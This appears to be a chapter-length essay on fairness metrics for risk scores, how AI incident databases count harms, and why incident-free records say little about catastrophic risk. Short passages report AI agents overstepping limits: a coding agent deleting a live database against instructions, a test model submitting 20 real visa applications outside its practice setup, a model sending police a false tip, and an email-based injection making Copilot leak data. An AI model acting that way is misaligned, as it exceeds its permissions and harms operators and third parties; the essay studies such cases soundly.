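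Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person would have got the same result if they had belonged to a different group. To test this, an analyst has to change not only the person's recorded race but also everything that race has affected. For example, if police stop young Black men more often, a Black defendant with two earlier arrests might have had none if he were white, and the test has to use the record he would have had. The analyst therefore needs a model of how race has affected his life, and analysts who build different models will get different answers.

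### Why a score cannot satisfy them all

Chouldechova's proof that equalized odds and predictive parity conflict needs only the prediction table. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, N × p reoffend, and the score flags all of them except the share it misses:

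correct flags = N × p × (1 − FNR)

If 60% of flags are right, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 right ones. In general, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones:

wrong flags = N × p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, which is N × (1 − p). N cancels, leaving Chouldechova's identity:

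FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds that a member of the group reoffends, and the designer of a score has no control over it. Take two groups of 1,000 people. In both, 60% of flags are right and the score misses 35% of reoffenders. The base rate is 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in the other:

base rate 0.5: FPR = 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 = 43%

base rate 0.3: FPR = 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 = 19%

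The score flags about 217 of the 500 people who did not reoffend in the group with the higher base rate (43%), and about 130 of the 700 in the other group (19%). The designer could lower the 43% to 19% and keep flags right 60% of the time, but the score would then miss 72% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. Alternatively, the designer could equalise both error rates across the groups, but flags would then be right less often in the group with the lower base rate, as happened in the hospital example.

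The same arithmetic accounts for much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. Suppose that, for both groups, the share of flags that were correct and the share of reoffenders who were missed had matched the rates in ProPublica's whole sample. The difference in base rates alone would then have produced false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%.

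Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that the conflict does not depend on the threshold for flagging someone. They set three conditions for scores that are probabilities. Scores must be accurate within each group, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk in each group reoffend. Reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must non-reoffenders.

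A few lines of algebra show the problem. Call the average score of reoffenders x and that of non-reoffenders y. The average score in a group is then p × x + (1 − p) × y. If scores are accurate, that average must equal the base rate p, which means

p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y

When x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation can hold for both only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the score gives every reoffender 100% and everyone else 0%. The conflict therefore has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. If base rates are equal, even a useless score that gives everybody the same number can meet all three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers any method of assigning probabilities, so a judge who estimates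 risks without software faces the same conflict.

### What newer work adds to the impossibility results

These proofs concern conflicts between definitions, but *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) argues that disparities can be unavoidable even under a single definition. Suppose a small group makes up a tenth of the population, and the best possible system, given the information it has, gets 20% of that group's cases wrong and 5% of everyone else's. The system's overall error rate is 6.5%. Since no system can get below 20% for the small group, equal error rates would mean at least 20% for everyone. Than proves a general version of this trade-off for any kind of loss.

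The 20% is a minimum only for the information the system has. A hospital that misdiagnoses patients with sparse records might lower it by taking fuller histories. The theorem therefore doesn't justify accepting a particular gap until someone has checked whether better information would shrink it.

Than also argues that learning from limited data creates disparities even where a perfect rule exists, because small groups supply few examples. This explanation is plausible, but one of the supporting bounds is weaker than it sounds. It shows that, in the worst case, a ratio between two groups' errors will average at least 1/4, but equal errors can give a ratio of 1, so the bound is consistent with no disparity. It is easier to accept Than's remaining result, that a model too simple to capture a group's pattern will keep failing that group however much data it gets.

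Than measures disparity as a ratio. A tiny denominator can inflate that ratio, so the theorem on limited data replaces any denominator below a chosen floor with the floor. With a floor of 1%, the 138 to 1 ratio from the face-matching test would become 5.5 to 1. Someone still has to choose the floor, with little guidance from the mathematics.

### The sociotechnical criticism

Many critics think that the search for the right metric starts in the wrong place. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) makes this case. A sociotechnical system is a piece of software together with the people and institutions around it. The paper describes five "traps" that computer scientists fall into when they study the software alone.

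In the framing trap, researchers assess a score but leave out the judge who reads it. A tool that passes every test may still lead to unfair detentions if judges follow high scores for Black defendants and overrule them for white ones. The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting it wasn't designed for, such as when a court uses a bail score in sentencing. The ripple effect trap is forgetting that software changes the organisation that adopts it. Judges may, for instance, come to see their job as managing risk and think less about what a defendant deserves.

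The formalism trap is to assume that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. A defendant may also want procedural fairness, including a chance to see and answer the evidence, which error rates do not measure. The solutionism trap is to assume that technology must be part of the answer. A county that jails too many people who cannot afford bail might do better to stop requiring money than to buy a fairer risk score. Selbst and colleagues warn of these traps but do not estimate how often they occur or how much harm they do.

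Jacobs and Wallach, whose objection is narrower, call fairness an essentially contested concept, meaning that people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. Evidence may settle a disagreement about how to measure a shared idea of fairness. But Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about what fairness requires, which more data from Broward County could not have settled. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue openly about values in such disputes, because mathematical arguments tend to exclude the people a system will affect most.

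Both sides in the COMPAS dispute also used arrests as a proxy for crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some high-risk flags counted as correct only because of how police behaved, and differences in policing explain part of the gap in base rates.

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) treats the impossibility theorems as a reason to look beyond single decisions. The theorems apply to one decision and treat the base rates and the consequences of a flag as fixed. Green would first ask what injustice a reform should address, and only then whether an algorithm could help. One kind of reform would reduce the inequalities that make base rates differ. Another would make the consequences of a flag less severe, for example by having it lead to help with transport to court instead of jail.

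Both reforms are consistent with the mathematics. Equal base rates are one of the exceptions Kleinberg and colleagues identified, and lower stakes would make the remaining disparity matter less. Green's argument is convincing as advice to a legislature, but it gives less guidance to a judge who has forty bail hearings this week and can't change the base rates before deciding them.

### Critics who want better predictions

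Other researchers reject the popular metrics because using them can make decisions less accurate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that unequal error rates are a poor sign of discrimination, since a decision-maker who treats everyone alike will usually produce them.

Suppose a score gives every defendant their true risk of reoffending, which is either 70% or 10%, and a court detains everyone at 70%. Group A has 500 people at each level, and group B has 200 people at 70% and 800 at 10%. In group A, 600 people would not reoffend, and the court detains 150 of them, a false positive rate of 25%. In group B, it detains 60 out of 780, or about 8%. The rates differ even though every score is correct and the threshold is the same for everyone. To raise group B's rate to 25%, the court would have to detain another 150 people at 10% risk, 135 of whom would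 not reoffend. To lower group A's rate to 8%, it would have to release about 346 people at 70% risk, about 242 of whom would reoffend.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also oppose the rule that a system should ignore characteristics such as race and sex, even though it seems fair. Women tend to reoffend less than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex will exaggerate their risk. In ProPublica's data, for example, 61% of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of the women. Northpointe offered a separate version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it.

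Accurate scores do not guarantee fair treatment either. A bank could estimate each applicant's risk from their neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. Its scores might be right on average for every group, yet the bank could still refuse loans to reliable borrowers in poor, mostly minority areas. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods.

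Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend that institutions make the best risk estimates they can, using protected characteristics where these improve accuracy, and then apply one threshold to everyone. They accept that biased arrest records can corrupt the estimates, and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which are probably less distorted than arrests for minor drug offences. They also accept that a single threshold can be wrong where a decision has wider effects. For example, a bank might set different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

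An expanded version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), argues more generally that rules limiting disparities, and rules limiting the influence of race or sex, typically lead to policies that everyone involved would trade for some other available policy. A college that followed popular definitions of fairness could admit students who were both less diverse and less well prepared than those it could otherwise have admitted. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) reaches similar results for definitions that depend on cause and effect, including counterfactual fairness. One prominent definition would require a college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

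These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a metric into a system as a fixed constraint, but less so for someone who uses the metric to decide what to investigate. The proofs also assume that people judge a policy by its outcomes, such as how diverse and well prepared a class of students is. Someone who thinks equal treatment matters in itself has a reason to keep the constraint even when it makes those outcomes worse.

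Using a single threshold also involves a value judgement. Rahman and colleagues point out that it treats differences in risk between groups as legitimate, while others see them as products of discrimination that a fair system should correct. They propose keeping the formal measures and letting people choose among them. Three either-or choices give eight metrics: whether to compare individuals or groups, whether to accept existing differences in risk, and whether to look at everyone's predictions or only at those of people who truly qualify. Judges, defendants' advocates and others would then assign a weight to each metric, and the software would search for a compromise. The weights make people's values visible, which partly meets Jacobs and Wallach's request, but the proposal doesn't settle who gets to set the weights.

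### Nearly 800 measures

Researchers have proposed many more definitions of fairness than those in the COMPAS dispute. *Measuring What Matters: Connecting AI Ethics Evaluations to System Attributes, Hazards, and Harms* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures from 257 computing papers, most published between 2017 and 2023. Fairness accounts for 46% of the measures, transparency for 21%, privacy for 14% and trust for 11%. Seven other principles, including dignity and responsibility, account for the rest.

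The review's figures give some support to the sociotechnical critics. Of the fairness measures, 87.5% test a model or its output. Across all principles, only about a quarter of the measures assess how people interact with the output, and most measures that cover a whole system concern energy use and other environmental effects. For COMPAS, that would mean having many more ways to test the score than to test what judges do with it. The measures also cover harms unevenly. Rismani and colleagues classed 205 measures as relating to harm to social systems, but none of these dealt with political, economic or cultural harm.

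Only 213 of the measures (27%) include a criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those come with any discussion of what threshold would be appropriate. Most of the criteria call for some form of parity, which real systems seldom reach, so practitioners fall back on conventions like the four-fifths rule. Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced.

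The exact percentages depend on judgement, because two researchers did most of the sorting and many measures could fit several categories. The review covers measures that academics proposed, mostly before chatbots came into wide use, and companies may test their systems differently. Neither limitation is likely to overturn the main finding that researchers have put much more effort into inventing measures than into connecting them to injuries.

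### From a gap to an amount of harm

Fairness has many definitions partly because a prediction can wrong people in different ways. It can lead a court to jail someone who would have stayed out of trouble, mislead a judge about what a flag means, or lead to different treatment for two similar people. Each disparity metric shows which group suffers one of these wrongs more often, but not how bad the wrong is.

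Chouldechova adds the missing quantity for a simple sentencing rule, under which flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the average extra penalty for Black defendants is

extra penalty = (maximum − minimum) × (false positive rate for Black defendants − false positive rate for white defendants)

If the maximum is a year longer than the minimum, the COMPAS rates give 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about two and a half extra months in jail. If a flag means only an extra one-hour appointment with a supervisor, the same gap amounts to about 13 minutes. If a flag brings a place on a useful drug treatment programme, the false negative rate matters more, and white reoffenders are more likely to miss out.

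## What does a count of AI incidents record?

An AI incident enters a count after someone notices a harm, connects it with an AI system and publishes an account, and someone else adds it to a list. This requires much less data than a disparity metric, which researchers calculate from data on everyone a system judged, including the people it treated well. The two best-known lists, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, are compiled very differently.

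### How an event becomes an entry

An entry in the AI Incident Database begins when someone submits a news article, court filing or other public document. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), editors then check that the document describes a specific event, and ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If not, and no existing entry covers the event, they create an entry with a date, a neutral description of about 500 characters, and the names of the developer, the deployer and the people harmed. They add later articles and lawsuits about the same event to that entry. In 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), more than 3,000 reports supported just over 750 incidents.

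The editors define an incident as an event in which an AI system played a part in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. They do not investigate every claim themselves, so a recorded harm may be only an allegation. An event usually counts as a near harm only if someone or something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, the event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

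The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, first from a summary and then from the articles themselves. Another model writes the title and summary and checks for duplicates by comparing each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones.

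The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a harm on the OECD's list. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such a harm. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice that nobody follows, the monitor could list the story as a hazard. The database's editors would usually file it as an "issue" and leave it out of the incident count.

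### Two totals that do not compare

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 233 incidents in the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, up from fewer than 100 a year until 2022. For the OECD's monitor, it reports a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) reports that the database held 1,597 incidents in total on 27 July 2026. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined both collections with a third and removed duplicates and events without harm, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, including 6,129 from the monitor.

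The monitor recorded more in one month than the database did in all of 2025. This difference is a poor measure of how many harms the database misses, because the two collections use different sources and count different things. The monitor searches the news in many languages, while the database's human editors work mostly from English-language coverage of prominent cases. The monitor also lists hazards, and its total can combine these with incidents.

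The monitor's series is also hard to interpret. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older entries. Its methodology page gives the average number of new incidents and hazards as about 10 a day in one place and about 30 in another. Only the lower figure is close to Stanford's monthly average. An article published more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry. A lawsuit filed months after a chatbot gave bad advice could therefore add a second incident to the monitor, while the database would add the lawsuit to the original incident.

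Even with perfect sorting, someone has to decide how many incidents a cluster of events contains. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them. The search found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 were about individuals, so they can't account for most of that total. The other six were three safety tests and three composite accounts, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users.

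The number of entries grew sixfold, while the number of harms they covered grew at least five-thousandfold, mainly because a few entries covered very large numbers of people. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of how much more dangerous chatbots became in a year. The database's rules for related incidents are reasonable for people looking up cases, but they make totals harder to interpret. Editors can group near-identical incidents as "variants" of the first, and can also keep an entry for a whole fraud campaign alongside entries for particular frauds within it.

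### When a test counts as an incident

*Incident 1305* in the AI Incident Database is the National Physical Laboratory's test of police face-matching software. The entry is dated 5 December 2025 and is based on four press reports. It lists Black and Asian people in the UK among those allegedly harmed, but it doesn't describe an event in any particular person's life. It adds one incident to a yearly total, the same as an entry about a death would.

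There is a case for including it, because police had been running thousands of searches a month with this software and some had very probably produced false matches. But the incident is dated by its disclosure. If the Home Office had published the test a year earlier, the incident would have been dated 2024, even though the software would have treated people the same way. More audits would also lead to more recorded incidents, so a country that tests its systems carefully could look worse than one that doesn't.

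*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records about AI agents, systems that act through software tools with some independence. It tries to separate cases in which a real party suffered a consequence from those in which somebody only demonstrated that one was possible. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer.

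| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The overall share of cases with real harm is 38%, but it would fall if security researchers published more demonstrations, even if agents harmed as many people as before. The mix of sources also affects comparisons within the registry. In records where a generative system acted, 8% of cases with simple assistants involved real harm, compared with 54% of cases with fully autonomous agents. Researchers had supplied most of the cases with assistants, while most of those with fully autonomous agents came from real use, so the difference can't be attributed to autonomy alone. When Kumar and colleagues gave every level of autonomy the same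 mix of sources, using the full registry, the shares ranged only from 34% to 45%.

They write that "no count in this paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy". This means the registry can't show how often agents fail, how common failures are, which company's agents are most dangerous or how well safeguards work. Their employer sells security products for agents, which could affect what they chose to collect, but this warning does little to help it sell them.

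### The denominator problem

A rising count has at least three possible causes. People may be using AI more, each use may have become more dangerous, or a larger share of harms may be reaching the database:

incidents recorded = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a medical chatbot in one year and 25 million in the next, while its developer makes it safer and journalists take more interest in it.

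| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 25 million | × 2.5 |
| Harms per million conversations | 40 | 20 | × 0.5 |
| Total harms | 400 | 500 | × 1.25 |
| Share of harms recorded | 25% | 40% | × 1.6 |
| Incidents recorded | 100 | 200 | × 2 |

The count doubles although each conversation has become half as dangerous. Despite the lower rate, the chatbot harms 100 more people than it did the year before. Someone choosing whether to use it should look at the rate, and a health ministry needs both the rate and the total, but the incident count gives neither.

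*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls the missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. The denominator is the number of occasions on which a harm could have occurred, and for most AI systems nobody publishes it. For example, nearly all of the largest American companies use software to manage job applications, but nobody publishes how many hiring decisions AI influences.

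Self-driving cars are the exception. Crashes do visible damage and companies must report them, which raises the share that gets recorded. Miles driven are also recorded, so regulators can calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies or years, though a fair comparison requires similar roads and weather.

Even hospitals, which track patients closely, have no obvious denominator for a rate of harm. Suppose 10 patients come to harm in a month in which an AI system was active in 1,000 patient visits, made 5,000 recommendations to clinicians and generated 200,000 outputs, most of which nobody saw. The rate is 1% per visit, 0.2% per recommendation or 0.005% per output. Santoro prefers none of these outright, though recommendations come closest to the moments when the system can change a patient's care. None of the rates would show whether the patients would have come to harm anyway.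 To calculate a disparity, hospitals would also need a separate denominator for each group of patients.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for working with existing data. An analyst first states exactly who is at risk, what exposes them, what harm to count and over what period, then estimates how exposure and harm changed between two periods, using surveys and other partial sources. If experts' estimates span more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to answer. Comparing periods helps because the share of harm that gets reported cancels out if it stays constant. In the chatbot example, if the share had stayed at 25%, the count would have risen from 100 to 125, in proportion to the harm. The comparison does not help if the share changes, as it probably will after a wave of lawsuits and headlines.

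### Which harms go unrecorded

Both collections depend on what journalists find worth reporting, which favours sudden and dramatic events. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes the database's own definition of an incident as "eventy". Unlike a fatal crash, the harm from a hiring tool that rejects slightly too many women for three years has no single date or place. Incident counts therefore miss much of what fairness researchers study, though they include many harms unrelated to group differences.

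In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) make the same point about gradual harms, such as a loss of critical thinking or damage to the climate. They also show how much judgement goes into coding the cases that do appear. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst plausible outcome. In one case, a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down. They coded this as a wrong decision that had seriously harmed the user, although the dog may have been beyond help.

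Companies could fill some of the gaps, since they see failures that never reach the press. Two studies from 2026 looked for known incidents in the reports that American public companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Chincholikar and Chawla began with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and could match 307 of them to 21 companies. They searched each company's main filings for the following twelve months. The companies specifically disclosed only four incidents (1.3%), and three more appeared only through a related legal case. For another 278, the filings contained general language about a similar technology or harm, and for the remaining 22 they contained nothing related.

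The search seems to have missed little. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures. Most of the few incidents that did appear in filings had cost a lot of money or led to legal action. The property company Zillow, for example, lost about $304 million.

Allmendinger and colleagues asked a looser question, whether a company had ever warned investors about that type of risk. They used language models to classify incidents and filings, and checked samples against a human coder. In half of the 1,901 incidents for which a company had filings before and after, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. Companies disclosed the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation.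 Companies reported 1.7% of the incidents themselves. The share of incidents without a general warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

None of this shows that companies broke the law. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a company as large as Alphabet can have many incidents that fall short of that. But outsiders therefore can't use company filings to check the incident databases. Both studies start from incidents that were already public, so they can't estimate how many stay secret. They also exclude privately owned companies, including OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

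### What mandatory reporting would add

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems to national authorities. Much of this reporting is probably still to come, because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Santoro, writing in April 2026, had expected the reporting to begin that August. The Act also requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, nobody has a duty to combine the two sets of reports or publish them.

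In the US, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to a handful of leading developers, as will New York's RAISE Act from 2027. Both laws cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither covers a biased hiring tool or requires public disclosure of incidents.

Federal reporting is less settled. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes several steps from October 2026. A White House task force said AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would define kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting.

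Under the guidance, an event counts as an incident when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if they affect nobody outside the company. A model Anthropic was testing could not load a practice copy of a visa form, so it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. This looks like an incident under the guidance, but it is doubtful that anyone was harmed, and it could be counted as one event or as 20. Federal totals would therefore not be comparable with totals from the existing databases either.

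Mandatory reports could include cases that no journalist has heard of, with logs and an account of the cause. They would still depend on companies noticing what went wrong. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company did not detect it until late September. Companies also have reasons not to investigate thoroughly. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a frank written account of a failure is what an injured person's lawyers would want to find. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, where sharing information is already normal and less likely to expose a company to lawsuits.

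That may be the realistic place to begin, but it would leave discrimination and most everyday errors for later. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of reporting systems in safety-critical industries, and considers voluntary channels and near misses as well as mandatory thresholds. A voluntary channel could collect smaller harms that no law requires anyone to report. To calculate rates from any of these reports, regulators would also have to require figures on use, but the duties described here mainly cover incidents.

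### What incident records are good for

Incident records are much better at showing how things go wrong than how often. For example, Kumar and colleagues compared their registry, which includes 92 agent failures without an attacker, with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. They found that every test involved an attacker who planted malicious instructions, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a customer's database when there is no attacker. Test designers can act on this finding without knowing how common such deletions are.

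Li and colleagues similarly found that most of 499 incidents with generative AI came from how people used the systems, including deliberate misuse, and that most harmed someone other than the user. A safety measure that only warns users about mistakes would do little for a person whose face appears in someone else's fake video. The proportions may reflect what newspapers choose to print, but the records still show that people's use of these systems can harm others, and developers should plan for that.

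Incident records also reveal repeated failures. McGregor started the database because companies kept making the same mistakes without learning from one another, whereas airlines had become safer by studying past accidents. If triage systems at two hospitals overlook patients with sparse medical records in the same way, the second report is useful even when nobody knows how many hospitals use the software. It gives other hospitals a specific fault to check for and makes it harder for the supplier to dismiss the first case as a fluke.

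A single record can be enough to show that a type of harm is possible. In the Replit case, for example, a coding agent destroyed live data against instructions. Having no such cases on record would not have shown that the danger was absent.

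## Why can past incidents not show a catastrophe that has not happened?

The incident databases hold thousands of entries, and none of them is a global catastrophe. This is some evidence of safety, but weaker than it seems, because the record covers only a few years, may lack the rare events that would do most of the harm, and describes systems that companies have since replaced. The databases also could never include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

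### What a run of quiet years rules out

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of one year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli start from the same formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which is about software that controls aircraft and reactors.

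To find out which values of p a quiet record rules out, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten years without a catastrophe rule out, at the usual 95% standard, only annual risks above about 26%, because any higher risk would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a decade. This doesn't suggest that the risk is close to 26%, since a risk of one in a billion would probably produce the same record.

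There is a handy approximation. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

To bring the bound down to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 quiet years.

Counting uses instead of years doesn't help. If people had 10 billion conversations with chatbots in those ten years and none led to a catastrophe, the bound on the risk is about 3 in 10 billion per conversation. If they have another billion conversations next year, the bound on that year's risk is 26% again.

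Engineers met this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli consider a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers how much confidence to place in a program that has never failed, starting with no idea how reliable it is. Under their model of that ignorance, a program that has run for t years without failure has a t/(t + s) chance of running another s years without failure. It therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. After ten years without failure, the chance of another year without one is about 91%, and the chance of another 100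 years is about 9%.

An engineer with good reasons to trust a design can be more confident than testing alone would allow, but most of that confidence has to come from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that testers who see a program run for 1,000 hours without failing can give it even odds of lasting a million hours only if they gave it roughly those odds before the test.

### When rare events do most of the harm

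A short record is especially misleading when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI failures come in four sizes, and that each size kills a hundred times as many people as the one below it but is only ten times rarer.

| Deaths per event | Average frequency | Expected deaths per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
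|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once a year | 10 | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | Once in 10 years | 100 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Once in 100 years | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10 million | Once in 1,000 years | 10,000 | 1% |

Events of the two largest sizes account for 99% of the expected deaths, yet about nine decades in ten would contain none of them. A decade with ten of the smallest events and one that killed 1,000 people would average 110 deaths a year, while the true expected figure is 11,110. In the rare decade with a 10-million-death event, the average would be at least 90 times too high. The average would be close to the true figure only in the roughly 9% of decades with exactly one 100,000-death event and none of the largest.

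The result depends on how quickly large events become rarer. If each hundredfold increase in deaths made a failure a thousand times rarer, the smallest events would account for about 90% of the expected deaths, and a ten-year record would capture most of the expected harm. Nobody knows which pattern AI harms follow. The number of small incidents can't distinguish the two patterns, because both produce about ten a decade. A decade without a 1,000-death event wouldn't distinguish them either, since more than a third of decades would have no such event even under the heavy-tailed pattern.

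### Records of older systems

The calculations so far assume that p stays the same. Butler and Finelli point out that if a program's chance of failure changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing.

AI developers often replace their models and connect them to new tools, and customers find new uses for them. If the invented hospital went ten years without an incident while using triage software that only ranks patients, its managers would learn little from that record about a successor that can also change prescriptions, even if the supplier sold both under the same name.

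Littlewood and Strigini argue that a good record with past products is evidence about a new one only if the new product closely resembles them, and that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. They ask, for example, whether building a system that lands aircraft automatically is similar to building one that passes the pilot's commands to the wings and tail by computer.

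Even if each new product were a fair sample from the same process, a short run of successes would prove little. After n successes in n attempts, someone who started out ignorant of the success rate should give the next attempt a probability of success of

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

If a company has released ten models without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives an 11/12 chance that the eleventh will also avoid one, which leaves about an 8% chance that it will cause one. The 8% comes entirely from how short the record is, not from any fault found in the eleventh model.

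Growth in use also makes the past record weaker evidence about future risk. If people use AI as much next year as they did in the previous ten years combined, the upper bound on next year's risk rises from 26% to 95%, even if each use is as safe as before.

Systems can also get safer. Developers who repair faults as they appear tend to remove the ones that cause the most failures first. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can add a new fault, but after enough successful repairs an old record will overstate the danger. A record of earlier systems could therefore overstate or understate the danger, and its length doesn't show which.

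### The anthropic shadow

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described a bias, which they called the anthropic shadow, that could affect even a record millions of years long. They were mainly concerned with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions. People can study the past only if their ancestors survived it, so the record they study will contain too few of the disasters that leave no survivors.

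Imagine 1,000 worlds like ours. A disaster strikes 500 of them and kills everyone in 450. That leaves 550 worlds with people in them, of which only 50, or 9%, have the disaster in their past. Historians who counted past disasters across the surviving worlds would put the risk at 9% when it was really 50%. In general, if a disaster has probability P and people survive it with probability Q,

share of surviving worlds with a past disaster = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

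When Q is zero, the share is zero however large P is.

The main objection is that people can estimate the risk without counting past disasters, by asking how probable each level of risk made the record they have, including their own survival. Of the 1,000 dangerous worlds, 500 have people in them and no disaster in their past. Among 1,000 safer worlds, of which an equally deadly disaster strikes only 5%, the number is 950. A clean record therefore favours the lower risk by 1.9 to 1.

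Someone who accepts the shadow argument would leave out the empty worlds, because nobody could find themselves in one. Of the inhabited dangerous worlds, 91% have a clean record, compared with 99% of the inhabited safer ones. The ratio falls to about 1.09 to 1, so a clean record is almost no evidence that a world is one of the safer ones.

Philosophers disagree about whether survival counts as evidence. They often discuss the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. She could not have lived to observe a hit, but she would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has also argued that the anthropic shadow does not bias estimates of risk from the historical record.

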